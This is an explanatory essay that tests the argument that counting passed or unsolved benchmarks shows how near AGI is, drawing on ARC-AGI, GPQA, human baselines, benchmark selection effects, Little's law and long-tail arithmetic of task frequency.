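# Forecasting general AI capability by counting unsolved benchmarks

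## The argument that passed benchmarks show how near AGI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people on nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, executives and investors disagree about how near it is, and because there is no direct way to measure this, many of them rely on indirect evidence. AI developers test their systems on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks. The systems have done well on more and more of these, so the small number left to pass can seem to show that AGI is near.

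Scores on some of the tests have risen very fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules and aim the player has to work out without instructions. According to *Results*, the running score table of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, the best AI score rose from 7.78% on July 9, 2026 to 99.95% on September 2. Four days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

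### Scores, human baselines, and two words for success

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A typical benchmark is GPQA, which has several hundred graduate-level science questions and scores a system by the percentage it answers correctly. Greg Burnham recalls in the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA's makers had experts try one another's questions, to check that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. The podcast is from Epoch AI, a research group that builds its own benchmarks.

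A score of 70% means little without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Whether an AI has "passed" can depend on how that baseline is chosen. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This is slightly harder to beat than the performance of the median person tested, because it excludes players who gave up. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had originally used the second-best human player as the baseline. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the problem was that in at least one level an unlucky early choice put the minimum number of actions out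 of reach, however well the person played afterwards.

A benchmark score can also depend on what counts as the AI. Astra scored 62.7% when ARC Prize ran it in a standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), where the model could carry forward only the notes it saved. It scored 99.9% in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are correct, but they measure different combinations of model and software.

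A benchmark is passed when the best AI scores at or above a stated human baseline. It is saturated when the best systems score so close to the ceiling that it can no longer distinguish them. ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the ARC series, is clearly saturated. ARC Prize's table lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between June and November 2026, all at exactly 98.5%. People often use "passed" and "saturated" interchangeably, but either can be true without the other. If specialists average 60% on a test and the best AI scores 75%, AI has passed the test, but there is still plenty of room to rank systems. If ordinary people get every item right and all the leading systems score 98%, the test is saturated, though strictly no AI has passed it. Only "passed" compares AI with people, so a forecaster who counts saturated benchmarks to track progress toward human-level AI is not counting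 how many human baselines AI has reached.

### Where the finish line is

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it as a book title in 2001. The many definitions proposed since then differ on which people the AI has to match and on which tasks.

The lowest bar commonly set for AGI is the median human. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described AGI as the equivalent of "a median human that you could hire as a coworker", in an interview quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire*. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a similar baseline, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would place an AI on the distribution of human scores for each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention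 and social cognition. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard: the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted domains. It leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how that people use in their jobs.

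The highest of the usual bars for AGI is the performance of skilled professionals. A 2023 DeepMind scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, grades systems against adults who already have the relevant skill. A system is "competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. Skilled adults are the more practical comparison because employers do not fill most jobs with randomly selected people, as Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*. OpenAI's charter goes further by requiring highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a standard that includes the job know-how that Hendrycks and colleagues set aside.

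People can reach opposite verdicts from the same scores. In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester set three criteria for AGI: learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester judged that Astra barely met them, relying heavily on the ARC-AGI-3 result. ARC Prize, which produced that result, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it did not call Astra AGI. They disagree mostly about what counts as AGI and hardly at all about the scores. Altman's position has also shifted. In a later interview reported by Windows Central, he said of AGI that "we never defined that" and proposed agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by".

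### The premises, and three versions of the argument

Stated with some care, the argument from passed benchmarks has three premises:

1. The benchmarks on the list represent general capability, meaning how well a system does across the whole range of tasks people might give it, tested or not.
2. The share of those benchmarks that AI has passed is rising.
3. A system with full marks on the list would be AGI.

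The unsolved count (the number or share of listed benchmarks that AI has not yet passed) is therefore supposed to show how much is left to do.

Few people dispute that the share of benchmarks passed has been rising on most lists, but how high it is depends on who wrote the list. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, adds three lower scores for the same model, with 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures. Astra is near the maximum on all three of the benchmarks in OpenAI's list, but on only half of the six in the combined list.

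The claim that the benchmarks represent general capability has drawn the most direct criticism. GPQA scores carry the label "graduate-level reasoning", but they are based on 448 multiple-choice questions in three subjects, and Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, argues that the questions do not test reasoning. Burnell and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks are not sufficient and find large gaps in what they cover, including learning, attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition. Burnham is more generous, arguing that a model that does well on GPQA can answer self-contained science questions of that kind, and that problems arise when people read more into the score.

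People use the premises in different ways, and the differences matter for what evidence could count against them.

This argument treats the share of benchmarks passed as the share of progress made toward AGI, so if AI has passed 90% of the list, it is 90% of the way there. The AI commentator Alan Thompson's running percentage countdown to AGI has this form. So does the "AGI score" of Hendrycks and colleagues, on which 100% signifies AGI, although they designed their battery for the purpose rather than counting existing tests. This reading also assumes that any ten benchmarks represent as much progress as any other ten. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to that assumption in the AGI score, because an average lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. GPT-5's score of 57%, for example, included a zero for storing long-term memories. A plain count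 of benchmarks can hide the same kind of gap.

The extrapolation version of the argument adds a rate of progress to predict when AGI will arrive. Its best-known statement comes from Jensen Huang, at Stanford in March 2024. Huang invited the audience to list "every single test that you can possibly imagine" and guessed that AI would do well on every one within five years, as TechCentral reported. That puts the date at about March 2029. Retellings tend to omit Huang's condition that for true AGI "you need to know what the definition of success is", which SIEPR's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2024) records. A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus is similar, in that forecasters predict when one system will meet every item on a short checklist of tests.

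The no-test-left version of the argument doesn't depend on how fast benchmarks are solved, and its careful form doesn't depend on a list of benchmarks either. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, gave the careful form in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), writing that AGI will be here when it has become impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". This covers every test that anyone could write, so a biased list of existing tests doesn't affect it, but it is also much harder to satisfy. A looser form, more common in debate, is that every test we have is solved, so a skeptic has nothing left to point to. This form doesn't distinguish between there being no gap and nobody currently being able to show one. Once all the tests are saturated, scores no longer put any upper bound on what a system can do, nor do they show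 what it cannot do.

Skeptics make the reverse argument, that AGI must be able to do everything people can, AI still gets something simple wrong, and therefore AGI is far off. If AGI is defined as being able to do every task people can, one such failure shows that it hasn't arrived, but not that it is far off. Chollet drew only the first conclusion in December 2024, when he argued that OpenAI's o3 model was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. Early tests suggested that o3 might score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would get over 95%. Less than two years later, in September 2026, an AI scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and in November another scored 95.8%. Todd, writing in early 2026, also denied that AGI had arrived and listed things that AI did worse than almost all humans, such as managing a project over more than a couple of days, but gave about a 25%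 chance that AI would automate AI research before 2029.

### Who accepts the argument

Hardly anyone defends all three premises in full, though Huang's 2024 forecast and Forrester's verdict come closest. Burnham defends the argument partly. He says that lists of things that would herald AGI have not been "terribly off base", because broad mixtures of tasks do reveal some general capability, though he concedes that chess was a poor sign. His example of a success is the Winograd schema test, which was once on a list of five signs of AGI and requires a system to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The world did not change overnight when AI mastered the test, but machines that handle language flexibly did turn out to matter. Tom Adamczewski, Burnham's colleague at Epoch AI, is warier, and admits that in 2020 a score of 50% on GPQA would have suggested far larger economic effects than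 those that followed.

On the other side, ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied to Huang's September 2026 announcement that it came with "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted by Forrester). The announcement is a poor example of the benchmark argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a similar claim days earlier, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

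### Ninety out of a hundred

In a toy case, AI has passed 90 of 100 benchmarks and passes 10 more each year. On the extrapolation version of the argument, AGI arrives in one year, when AI passes the last ten. On the closeness version, AI is 90% of the way to AGI, with no date implied. On the no-test-left version, the question is still open and depends on whether anyone can write a 101st test that people find easy and AI does not. On the mirror argument, AGI is distant because AI still fails ten benchmarks.

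The forecast depends on which human baseline is used. If AI passes 90 of 100 benchmarks against the median adult, the same scores might pass only 60 against skilled professionals. At ten new passes a year, the forecast is one year with the first baseline and four with the second, although the AI systems are the same. The count also doesn't show how close AI is to passing the rest. On the ten benchmarks it fails against the median adult, AI might be one point below the baseline, or it might score zero.

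For "AGI in one year" to follow, all of these would have to be true:

- The hundred benchmarks are a fair sample of the tasks people would give an AGI, and not just of the tasks that are easy to write down and grade.
- The list stays fixed. If researchers add ten unsolved benchmarks a year, 90 of 100 becomes 100 of 110 and then 110 of 120, and ten always remain.
- The last ten fall as quickly as the ten before them.
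- The human baselines belong to the people named in the definition of AGI.
- A single system passes everything. "Passed" refers to the best AI on each benchmark, so a hundred passes could in principle belong to a hundred different systems.
- Ability on the listed tasks carries over to tasks that are on no list, including rare ones.
- A system that passes a test does the corresponding work about as well in use, and does it reliably, attempt after attempt.

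## Which benchmarks get built, and how that shapes the count

Benchmarks are not a fair sample of tasks, and the list of them does not stay fixed, so two of those conditions fail. Both depend on the people who build benchmarks. Builders choose tasks partly for convenience and partly in response to what AI can already do, so the number of unsolved benchmarks reflects their choices as well as AI's progress. This bias, which comes from a non-random sample of tasks, is called a selection effect.

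### Tasks that current models fail

A benchmark can't rank systems if they all score 100% or all score zero. Builders therefore look for tasks that current models mostly fail but might soon manage. Burnham recommends this approach on Epoch AI's podcast, where he suggests releasing a few of the harder tasks early as a "trial balloon" and switching to another project if models solve them at once.

Builders have little reason to write new benchmarks for things AI already does well, such as correcting spelling, so a list of recent benchmarks understates what AI can do. The list also includes few tasks that AI has no prospect of doing for decades, so AI's progress looks faster on the list than it would across all tasks.

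Builders often misjudge how hard their tasks are. In Adamczewski's benchmark MirrorCode, an AI must write a program that behaves identically to an existing one. It gets the documentation and a working copy to experiment with, but not the source code. Adamczewski meant the benchmark to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before its release. The hardest task they could definitely do had a reference version of about 16,000 lines of code, and he guesses it would take an unaided engineer several weeks. They had not finished the programs of around 100,000 lines, though he thought they might with a larger computing budget.

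### Text-only, short and easy to grade

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham describes the usual recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours. He calls this recipe obsolete because AI has saturated so many of the tests that follow it, and he advises benchmark builders to drop at least one of these features.

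The recipe leaves out many ordinary tasks. Burnham's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labeled them, and asked AI systems to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, while people seemed able to finish in well under half an hour. He thinks one person could still build an interesting visual benchmark in a week, so effort alone doesn't explain why so many builders have stayed with text.

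This inflates the count if AI is better at the tasks that fit the recipe. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think it is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where someone can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. ARC Prize offers a possible explanation in its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and the field provides an exact check of correctness, because developers can then train on many checked solutions.

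That would make the unsolved count a less reliable guide to general capability, because answers that a computer can check are easy both to grade and to train on. But it is uncertain how much better AI does on these tasks than on ones that are harder to verify. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Burnham says it is less clear how well training carries over to the harder-to-verify tasks, and that it may carry over with little loss.

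### Hard for people

Benchmark builders who want a difficult test tend to start with what people find difficult, such as graduate science or competition mathematics. They seldom test things that people do without effort, like keeping track of who is annoyed with whom in a meeting. This matters because the tasks that are hard for AI are not always the ones that are hard for people, so a system that can do graduate physics may still fail at things people find easy.

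In July 2026, the tasks that were hard for AI were very different from the tasks that were hard for people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as having solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Yet GPT-5.6 scored only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ordinary people can finish in minutes. OpenAI then tripled the score by changing two settings in the test setup, so a forecaster who relied on the first score would have underestimated the model.

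Burnham also doubts that the remaining lapses of common sense matter much. For example, some models still recommend walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. He compares these errors to human cognitive biases, says they are getting harder to find, and expects AI to catch most of them during a larger task. On SimpleBench, which tests such questions systematically, models' scores have risen close to the human average. His argument is fair for trick questions, but it doesn't cover skills people find effortless that nobody has put in a benchmark.

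### Training toward the test

Developers have a reason to improve at a particular benchmark once it becomes well known. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples of how much benchmarks can influence the field. Poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 contributed to a long slump in AI funding, and a neural network's success on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep learning boom.

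The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how developers can train a model for a benchmark without seeing its private test questions. They ask a model to invent similar tasks and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of practice tasks, after which little in the real test is new to the model.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. The tasks in those benchmarks are grids of colored cells, which the model receives as grids of digits. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that its reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, even though the prompt had mentioned neither the colors nor the name of the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC material in training,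 though it doesn't show how much of the score came from that.

The software around a model, called a harness, can also be fitted to a test. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using a few of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, it scored 0% either way. Because of results like this, ARC Prize excludes scores from harnesses built for the test from its official leaderboard. To make training toward the test harder, it also keeps 110 of its 135 games private and makes them unlike the 25 public ones.

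Some gains are hard to explain by targeted training. Models have improved at Epoch AI's puzzles from a game it has not named, though probably no one trained them on that game. Models also do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Developers' attention probably makes models better at tested skills than at untested ones, but models are improving at the untested ones too.

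### GPQA from release to retirement

GPQA, a set of graduate science questions from the end of 2023, closely followed the old method and lasted unusually long. Experts wrote the questions and tried to answer one another's, which brought the cost to around $100,000, a figure many academics found shocking at the time.

The checking did establish that the questions were hard. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports that on GPQA Diamond, the 198 most challenging questions, experts with PhDs scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34% even with access to the web.

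AI scores jumped around the time of o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were saturated immediately, but GPQA still had room for improvement. Burnham dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after it was made. By September 2026, the test could barely distinguish the leading models. In *GPQA Diamond*, by the model-testing company Vals AI, the top model had 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions, and the third-placed model was behind by the equivalent of one and a half questions. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

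GPQA left the unsolved count when AI passed the experts' score of 65%, before AI saturated it at 95%. Retiring benchmarks such as GPQA can also change a forecaster's figures. If AI has passed nine of a leaderboard's ten benchmarks and the organizers retire five of those nine, the share passed falls from 90% to 80%, although no AI system has become worse.

### The ARC-AGI series

ARC Prize tries to avoid one of these selection effects by choosing tasks that are easy for people. It still selects tasks that are hard for AI, and it has released a new version as AI systems beat each old one. François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but required several steps of reasoning, and ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games.

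| Version | Released | Human results | Early AI score | Best AI score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Two testers scored 97% and 98%; a task takes about 30 seconds | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | At least two people solved every task; a task takes about 5 minutes | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At least two of ten people finished every game; most games take a few minutes | 0.5% (best model at launch) | 100.00% |

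The human results for the first two versions come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the solving times and early scores from the ARC-AGI-3 paper, and the latest scores from ARC Prize's results table. The early scores aren't strictly comparable, because contest entrants had to work with limited hardware. The human results also use different standards. "At least two people solved every task" shows that each task is possible for an ordinary person, but not that an ordinary person would solve them all.

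Each version of ARC-AGI lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about one, since The Decoder was already calling both effectively saturated when ARC-AGI-3 appeared. The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.95% in less than six months, at least in the more generous of ARC Prize's two test setups. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even on games it could finish, but the best model needed fewer moves than people on most levels.

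The ability has also spread beyond the largest laboratories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams scored above 85% in this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest, where systems run offline. The winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a top-ranked system that used an open-source model. On the public leaderboards, it scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 with four modest graphics processors and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with one. However, people designed these systems for the contest, and ARC Prize itself warns against reading the success of specialized systems as progress toward AGI.

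ARC Prize says the series measures a moving target. It aims to track the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, so it needs a new version whenever the old one stops showing a gap. After ARC-AGI-3, it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. AI is now close to or above the human results on all three versions, so a forecaster might count no unsolved ARC benchmarks. The release of the next version will probably raise that count to one without any change in AI systems.

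### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Humanity's Last Exam keeps the closed question-and-answer format but makes the questions harder. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) built it because models were scoring above 90% on popular tests, which were therefore no longer informative, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and its makers intended it to be the last closed-ended academic test. It could be the last of its kind even if AI still lacks many abilities, because experts may run out of short questions with known answers that AI gets wrong.

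FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, had a similar purpose, and its makers worked hard to make it last. The podcast's host says such benchmarks seem to approach saturation within a year or two. Epoch AI then built FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. A computer program must be able to check any proposed solution. Burnham, who reviews all the problems, says the main bottleneck is thinking of them, because few unsolved problems are both interesting and easy to check by program.

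Benchmarks made of open problems are hard to include in a count of passed benchmarks. No person has solved any of the problems, so the human baseline is zero, and an AI passes as soon as it solves one. Requiring AI to solve all of them sets a threshold far above any human's ability. Forecasters can't use either threshold to tell when AI will match people.

### The cost of building benchmarks

Useful benchmarks have become more expensive to build as AI has improved. GPQA cost $100,000, while the podcast's host speaks of benchmarks that cost millions. Human baselines are one reason. If 50 tasks take 32 hours each and two specialists attempt every task, the baseline requires 3,200 hours of work. At $300 an hour, that costs $960,000, before paying anyone to write the tasks.

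Tests for the general public can be much cheaper. ARC Prize paid about $12.78 for each attempt at a game, before small bonuses. At that rate, having ten people try each of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $17,000. Running OpenAI's Astra once through 55 of the games cost $26,098 in the standard setup. ARC Prize also had other expenses, including an in-house game studio and a custom game engine.

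Higher costs won't necessarily mean fewer new benchmarks. Adamczewski expects budgets to rise along with the rest of AI spending, because knowing what the systems can do becomes more important. He also guesses that AI makes him about twice as fast at building benchmarks, though he admits that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham sees some risk in projects that need six months of groundwork before anyone can try a sample task. He isn't very worried, because builders can first give an AI a similar task by hand and see how far it gets.

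### Why some benchmarks are always unsolved

The rate of building matters because it helps determine how many benchmarks are unsolved at any moment. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Researchers build 40 benchmarks a year, and AI takes an average of 1.5 years to pass each one. After this has gone on for a while, the number unsolved settles at 40 × 1.5 = 60. In general:

unsolved benchmarks = new benchmarks per year × average years until passed

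The number of unsolved benchmarks follows Little's law, which also gives the average number of customers in a shop from how often they arrive and how long they stay. As long as builders keep making harder tests at the same rate and AI keeps taking the same time to pass them, the count stays at 60 however capable AI becomes. Someone who expects AGI only once the count reaches zero could still be waiting long after AGI arrives.

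If building slows to 20 benchmarks a year, perhaps because costs have doubled, the number unsolved falls to 20 × 1.5 = 30 with no gain in ability. If every benchmark lasts exactly 1.5 years, the number falls in a straight line from 60 to 30 over 18 months, then stays at 30. A forecaster who extended the line would wrongly predict that AI will pass the last benchmark after another 18 months.

A fall from 60 to 30 could also mean that AI has sped up. If people build 40 benchmarks a year and each lasts only nine months, the count is also 30. The count is the same either way, so the forecaster has to look separately at how many benchmarks people are building and how long each one lasts.

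Using the share of benchmarks passed doesn't help. In the original example, researchers have built 200 benchmarks after five years, of which 60 are unsolved, so AI has passed 70%. The share is 85% after ten years and 90% after fifteen. It rises because passed benchmarks accumulate while the number unsolved stays at 60, and it would follow the same path whether AGI was two years away or fifty.

How long benchmarks last is more informative than how many remain unsolved. The three ARC-AGI versions lasted five years, one year and half a year, even though their designers tried to make each one harder to beat. This is some evidence that AI progress sped up, but it is weak on its own, because one organization built all three and a benchmark's lifetime also depends on how ambitious its builders were.

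### How much of human work the benchmarks cover

Several studies have compared benchmarks with the work people do, mostly using O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. The broadest, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), covers 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act in an environment such as a web browser), with 72,342 tasks in total. A language model labelled a large sample of those tasks by the areas of work and skills each one involved. In a check of 90 examples, human annotators agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

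Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the areas of work and 85.4% of the skills, which match 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET. Some of what they left out is physical work, which most of them were not meant to test.

Even the higher figure can overstate coverage, because a single task is enough for a skill to count as covered. Wang and colleagues found that the benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of US employment by their weighting. Dealing with other people is part of most jobs but is largely absent from the benchmarks. The most heavily tested area of work, computing and mathematics, employs 7.6% of American workers. Management gets 1.4% of the benchmark tasks and law 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues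 think this is mainly because benchmark builders prefer tasks that are easy to describe and verify.

Benchmarks can cover more work if their builders start from occupations. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) began with the O*NET database, narrowed it to 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations, and designed test tasks around the skills they require. By its own estimate, these test tasks cover 71.9% of the daily tasks involved. But a test task doesn't cover all the work that uses the skill it represents. Summarizing one file, for example, might represent a whole class of office tasks, some of them much harder.

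*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports both coverage and scores for its benchmark. For financial analysts, the benchmark covers 7 of the 14 relevant kinds of work activity, and leading AI models score 0.84 on average. For risk analysts, it covers 10 of 19, and the average score is 0.87. These scores are high, but they cover only about half of each job's relevant activities, and AI might do just as well or much worse on the rest.

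### Whether builders can fill the gaps

Burnham argues that benchmarks won't run out or become irrelevant, because any task you would like an AI to do today can become a benchmark if the AI still fails after you spend half a day trying to get it to work. This is a good reply to people who say that AI must be nearly at AGI because no tests are left. It helps less with the unsolved count, which includes only tests that someone has written.

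Builders are also paying more attention to work that people care about. Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents* announces JobBench, a May 2026 benchmark of tasks that professionals say they want to delegate. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and human graders. Burnham suggests borrowing judges from institutions that already have them. In 2025, for example, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. He also imagines AI systems submitting law review articles or entering short-story contests. Using such judges would let benchmarks cover many of the open-ended tasks that the old recipe excludes, though each result would take longer and cost more.

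Burnham's favorite recent example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. It tests many things that benchmarks miss, including dealing with people and responding to events as they happen. But it has no fixed set of tasks, so it isn't a benchmark in the usual sense and wouldn't be counted among the unsolved ones. Burnham expects much more testing of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies. If he is right, the number of unsolved benchmarks could shrink simply because the hardest tests are no longer benchmarks.

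## The last ten percent and rare tasks

Even if nobody added benchmarks to the list, the forecast of AGI in one year would still depend on AI passing the last ten as quickly as the previous ten. A common objection is that progress will slow, because the final part of a hard project often takes longer than everything before it. Alan Thompson's percentage countdown to AGI, for instance, slowed as it neared 100.

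### From the ninety-ninety rule to the march of nines

Programmers joke about this with the ninety-ninety rule, which comes from Tom Cargill of Bell Labs and was popularized by Jon Bentley in a 1985 magazine column. The first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. The total is 180% because software projects so often overrun. In the earlier toy case, AI passes ten benchmarks a year, so the first 90 take nine years. By the ninety-ninety rule, the last ten would take another nine years instead of one.

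On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led work on self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described progress in reliability (the share of attempts at a task that succeed) as a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He said each nine takes about the same amount of work, and guessed that his team got through two or three in about five years. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999%, which is four more nines, would take about seven to ten years.

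In the march of nines, each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. Getting from 90% to 99% therefore takes as much work as getting to 90%, which matches the ninety-ninety rule. But reliability never reaches 100%, so the work needed to finish a product depends on how many nines it requires. A product that is 90% reliable is half finished if it needs to be 99% reliable, and a fifth finished if it needs to be 99.999% reliable.

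Karpathy's evidence is his memory of one product, and he limited the claim to work in which failure has serious consequences. He said many jobs aren't like that. He excluded casual programming with AI but included production software, where one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that the last ten percent takes longest might mean that the remaining benchmarks are harder than the ones AI has passed, that the remaining kinds of task are each rare but very numerous, or that the remaining errors do more damage in long tasks. Each version of the claim needs different evidence. An AI could pass the hardest existing benchmark and still fail at an unusual request from a small firm. It could also handle 99% of individual requests and still fail most hundred-step projects.

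The remaining benchmarks are almost by definition harder, because AI tends to pass the easier ones first. But they will take longer to solve only if difficulty rises faster than ability. Successive versions of ARC-AGI have lasted less time before being solved, which suggests that ability rose faster than difficulty, at least on that benchmark.

### A million kinds of task

The long tail is the many kinds of task that are each rare but together make up much of real work. To estimate how much trouble it could cause, suppose, as an idealization, that work consists of a million types of task and each type's frequency is proportional to 1/rank. The second most common type then comes up half as often as the most common, and the hundredth comes up a hundredth as often. Word frequencies in English roughly follow this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law.

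The k most common task types account for a share H(k) / H(1,000,000) of all task occurrences, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. For large k, H(k) is approximately ln(k) + 0.577. H is about 12.09 for the 100,000 most common types and 14.39 for all million, so the most common 10% of types account for 12.09 / 14.39 = 84% of occurrences. Solving the same formula for k gives the number of types an AI needs for other levels of coverage.

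| Share of occurrences covered | Types needed, commonest first | Share of all types |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 750 | under 0.1% |
| 84% | 100,000 | 10% |
| 90% | 237,000 | 24% |
| 95% | 487,000 | 49% |
| 99% | 866,000 | 87% |

An AI that covers 90% of occurrences still lacks 763,000 of the million task types. If developers had to add types one at a time at a steady rate, covering the rest would take more than three times as long as covering the first 237,000. The gaps would also be easy to notice. Someone who does 20 tasks a day would meet an uncovered type about once a day at 95% coverage, and about once a week at 99%.

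The result is very different if "90%" refers to types of task instead of occurrences. An AI that handles the most common 900,000 types covers more than 99% of what people ask for. A count of unsolved benchmarks is closer to a share of types because it weights every benchmark equally. But benchmark builders don't choose the most common types first, so a forecaster can't infer either kind of coverage from the count.

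The arithmetic depends most on how steeply frequency falls with rank. If frequency is proportional to 1/rank^1.5, about 5,000 of a million types are enough for 99% coverage, and the tail hardly matters. If it is proportional to 1/√rank, the most common 10% of types cover only 32% of occurrences, and 99% coverage takes 98% of types. The total number of types matters much less. Under the 1/rank curve, 99% coverage takes 87% of the types when there are a million and 91% when there are 10,000. That curve is borrowed from language, and a forecaster would need measured task frequencies to replace it.

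The calculation also treats a rare task as no more valuable than a common one, although some people hold their jobs mainly because they can deal with a rare emergency. And it assumes that learning one type of task doesn't help with any other. An invoice in an unfamiliar layout is a new type of task for software written for the old layout, but not for a bookkeeper. The length of the tail therefore depends partly on how well the system generalizes.

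### A hundred steps in a row

Long tasks are a problem even for an AI that knows every type of task. If a job has 100 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. A benchmark of single steps would show this improvement as a gain of less than one percentage point, and people may have stopped paying attention to scores that close to the maximum.

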